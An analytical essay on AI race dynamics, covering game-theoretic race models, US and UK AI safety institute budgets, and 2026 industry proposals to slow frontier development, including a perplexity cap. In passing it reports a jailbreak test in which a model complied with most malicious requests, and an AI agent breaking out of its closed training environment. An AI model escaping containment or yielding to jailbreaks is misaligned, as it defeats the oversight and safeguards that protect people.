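*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

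Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
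2. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so winning is worth almost *s* − Δ.
3. Cutting safety therefore pays if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. A level above Δ/*e* would give the follower a reason to overtake.

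| Leader's lead | Safety at enmity 0.1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 90% at 1. Race framing affects both the lead and the enmity. A government that spends heavily to get ahead may increase the lead, which makes the race safer. But if it raises the money by telling people that defeat would be a catastrophe, it also increases the enmity, and if both double, the leader is no more careful than before.

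More competitors raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also raise the risk. With two teams at the same enmity, the risk falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, because neither discovers that its rival is close behind.

### What the model leaves out

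These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the actual risk from AI. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as giving every pair of teams the same enmity and leaving out changes over time. Teams in the model cannot pause, negotiate or inspect a rival. A disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster might kill everyone.

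For a government deciding what to fund, the 2013 model's main omission is safety research. Its precautions always slow developers by the same amount, and no spending can reduce that delay. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. In both models, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

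Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing also reduces safety research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Much of this research needs up-to-date models to study and to work with. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, so they learn less from it. A developer could make up for this by spending more on safety, if money can replace time.

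*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate software engineering for AI research and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies each put half of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. Safety researchers build up knowledge, and a year of their work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

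| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but every company spends 25% on safety | Not given | 54% |
| One rule limits research at every company | 69 months | 4% |

Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and does not present it as an estimate. The advantage of time over money also depends on his assumptions. In his model, half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power speeds up learning by only about 60%. Nobody has measured that share or how quickly the returns diminish. If safety research responded better to money, a large budget would look better and a slowdown less essential.

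### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Many people think of US-China AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by assuming that each country tries to maximize its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to be safe loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum they can get away with. Because this formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, racing is the better choice almost by definition.

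*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or race with a 15% risk of losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the states are equally capable, that the loser gets nothing, and that a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If only one races, it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3. Above that value, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. But if its rival races, a state that pauses wins nothing and runs the same risk, so it does better to race too. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on whether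 the states trust each other to pause.

The full model also varies the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues find four situations:

- Both states pause because they think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing.
- Both states race because they fear losing more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
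- Both prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind races to catch up.

This undermines the claim that no self-interested government could accept a moratorium, but it does not show that one is likely, because the outcome depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe. Officials may see it differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which in the model's terms means a very large advantage for the winner.

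Companies face much the same problem. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks and shows that two firms will both stop before the risk gets too high if each can see the other stop. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each may keep going until disaster strikes. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms are more likely to slow down if safety research advances faster, and less likely if rivals can hide what their unreleased models can do.

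In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals made a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. A developer who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one who learns that a rival has stopped can safely stop too, provided stopping is an option. Public money for inspecting AI companies is therefore most useful if there is some agreement on restraint to check.

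### Washington takes "safety" out of the name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards for industry. Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024. The administration asked for nearly $50 million for 2025, but Congress did not approve the increase. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

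President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute left the following month. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but it would also assess rival countries' AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

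CAISI's early work fits both halves of that job. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed security holes that CAISI's testers found in its ChatGPT agent. Later that month CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison is useful safety information, and the government also had an obvious reason to publish it because it wanted to persuade customers to buy American.

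Although CAISI's name changed, Congress again provided about $10 million for 2026, enough for a few dozen people at most. The administration requested a 28% cut to NIST for 2027, but the effect on CAISI is unclear from that figure. CAISI accounts for less than 1% of NIST's spending but relies on its laboratories and staff.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a better test of race framing, since its full title begins *Winning the Race*. Most of it concerns removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. But it also calls for:

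- a programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and the NSF, on three subjects: understanding how AI models work internally, keeping them under control, and making them resist attack;
- priority for the same three subjects in the government's next research plan for AI;
- events at which academics try to find faults in AI systems;
- more government testing of advanced models for risks to national security.

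Safety researchers had wanted most of these things for years. The plan made safety research an official part of winning the race but gave it no budget or cost estimates. Agencies therefore had to pay from their existing budgets or wait for Congress, and CAISI got no more for 2026 than its predecessor had received two years earlier. DARPA was already funding work on attacks against AI systems and on guarantees about their performance before the plan, so continued spending on such projects isn't evidence of new money.

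### London changes the name and keeps the money

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, from a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier that year. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

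The British institute has had far more money than its American counterpart. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers. It also remained interested in the longer-term dangers of AI after its name changed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The fund started with £15 million from government bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total had reached £27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 grants.

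The Alignment Project is a good example of safety research doing well under security language. Someone who cared mostly about bias in AI would see it differently, because that work stopped being a priority. It is also impossible to know whether the project would have received its money under the institute's old name. Britain was already spending generously on the institute before 2025, when ministers talked about safety and had just hosted the first international summit on it.

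### Safety's share of public AI research money

Neither government publishes how much of its AI research spending goes to safety, so estimating the share means dividing known safety budgets by total AI research spending.

The US safety total of about $20 million combines CAISI's $10 million with an NSF programme on safe learning systems, which provided about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, partly from a private foundation. This total leaves out safety projects inside general programmes at DARPA, the Department of Energy and the NSF, so the second row uses an assumed total five times as large. Federal agencies were reporting roughly $3 billion a year of AI research by the mid-2020s.

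For Britain, the safety figure is the institute's £66 million budget. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, or £400 million a year. Adding the institute's budget brings the total to £466 million. The last row doubles the £400 million to allow for supercomputers, defence research and other public spending.

| Estimate | Safety money a year | Public AI research money a year | Safety's share |
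|---|---|---|---|
| United States, named programmes only | $20 million | $3 billion | 0.7% |
| United States, five times as much safety work | $100 million | $3 billion | 3% |
| Britain, main research funder only | £66 million | £466 million | 14% |
| Britain, with other public spending | £66 million | £866 million | 8% |

The figures come from different years, and the institutes' budgets also cover testing, so the British estimate would be lower if it counted only research. Still, rounding can't explain the gap between the two countries, and even the generous American estimate is below the 5% that Congress reserved for ethics research on the human genome. The low estimate is close to the 0.8% that the NCI spent on smoking in 1977.

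Companies do a great deal of safety research, much of which depends on models that no university could afford to build. But a company has little reason to publish a finding that would delay its own product, so this research does not fully make up for a small public share.

### Does racing sacrifice safety or pay for it?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments use the AI race to justify removing safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three false promises.

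- **A lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears.
- **Faster innovation.** He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, as environmental standards did for electric cars.
- **Greater security.** He replies that unregulated AI also helps hostile states and terrorists, and could eventually escape human control.

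His first reply is better supported than the second. In the 2013 model, closely matched rivals take the greatest risks, so a shrinking gap is a warning about racing as well as a reason not to expect a lasting lead. The evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, and car makers had decades to adapt. A rule that suits a car factory might badly delay an AI company whose models are out of date within months.

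His account of the politics is also incomplete. He cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed in order to beat China. That argument helped the ban pass the House in May 2025, but it did not persuade the Senate, which removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief behind a race to superintelligence, that the winner would gain overwhelming power, is also a reason not to start one. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack first. The developer might lose control of its system, and a government that kept control would have enough power to threaten its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, much like the third situation Roussel and colleagues describe.

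Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence, and that China does not yet seem set on racing. If China is not, American talk of a race could help create one. There is a precedent in the computing programmes of the 1980s, when DARPA set a target to match Japan's although its own managers thought Japan was heading in the wrong direction.

Supporters of racing have a serious reply, best known from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, but that a two-month lead is too short for this. In the two-team model, too, the leader's safety rises with its lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argues that a pause by one country would help its rival. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that a moratorium would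 "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, and race framing discourages that. Anyone who has justified a budget by the need to stay ahead will find it awkward to ask for a six-month delay. The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite military secrecy. Ord concludes that rivals in AI would also stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end, so researchers should do it early.

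Leaders in a race do sometimes give up some of their lead for safety. NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the Apollo fire and still won the race to the Moon, and OpenAI slowed down in 2026 while competing with Anthropic and Google. Both slowed down after something had gone wrong.

Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that security language protects some safety work from politicians who dislike the word "safety". CAISI survived a change of government and kept its access to company models. Britain's institute kept its budget and started a larger grant programme. But security language also narrows the subject. Research on bias, lost jobs or unhealthy dependence on chatbots fits a security agency less easily than work on cyberattacks and weapons. Whether alignment fits depends on whether officials see a model that ignores its instructions as a security threat, and the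 American plan and the British fund suggest that some do.

Race framing may also do harm by encouraging secrecy. Research that a government treats as a national security matter can become harder to publish, and the reactor researchers of the 1970s showed how much publishing matters. Secrecy can also damage trust between countries. Hatz describes two accounts of why the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed. In one, excessive secrecy was partly responsible. In the other, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way of keeping America ahead.

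### Does race framing change what people support?

If race framing reduces support for regulation, people who read about a race should be less willing to accept safety rules than people who don't. Few experiments come close to testing this. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave some of them different arguments about an AI arms race with China. They asked whether the US should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. On average, people weakly supported both and did not seem to see them as alternatives. This suggests the public could accept either policy from its leaders, but the survey did not ask about safety rules and took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

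*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study of behaviour rather than opinion. Volunteers competed in a game in which they could develop faster by taking more risk. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though their opponent's actions and how the first round went also mattered. This fits the models, in which the pressure to cut corners comes from the team that is behind. But the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data and had not predicted them. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm other people. Every version of the game included a rival, so the study can't show what happens when there is no race.

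Researchers could cheaply test whether race framing turns voters against regulation. They could describe the same safety rule to thousands of people, tell half of them that the country is in a race with China, and compare how many in each group support it. Until someone does this and repeats it with officials, claims that race framing has this effect rest on politicians' statements and the outcomes of particular bills.

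### The companies ask for limits

In 2026 the companies in the AI race began to call for ways to slow it down. In June Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible, and the following week OpenAI called for an international body to coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo reported. In July more than 1,200 AI workers, including staff at both companies, asked Washington for help with a plan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

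The calls grew louder in September, when Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced models so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported the idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that his statement appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day as figures showing that OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how fast it could safely go.

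Critics warn that government limits could protect the leading companies, and this suspicion is reasonable when those companies are asking for the limits. The concern is weaker when the limits restrict the leaders themselves and smaller companies can still catch up.

On 29 September the chip maker Nvidia and five AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it to make AI somewhat safer without slowing the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster. He also calculates that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule binding all of them, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

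Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November Pachocki proposed measuring how far models had advanced by their perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e*^loss, where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a set perplexity until they could show that they understood and could monitor their models well enough.

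Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should make the same commitment. Under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment, and that the company had lost ground to its competitors as a result of the pause.

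Perplexity has some advantages as a measure, since it gives companies a single number to compare and captures gains from better methods as well as from more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores, which give competitors a clearer view of its progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific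 problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He adds that companies could game the measure, and that a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He studied models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download, and tracked how those with the same perplexity improved over time. They improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. On a rough reading of Gan's scenario, that would stretch the 18 dangerous months to about 36, compared with 69 under Gan's common rule. The real effect could be smaller, because companies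 under a cap would have strong reason to look for other ways to improve their models.

The exchange still lets each of the two companies see part of what a rival is doing, which they need according to the models of racing. But because the published figures stop before reinforcement learning, a company could keep to an agreed limit and still pull well ahead without its rivals noticing.
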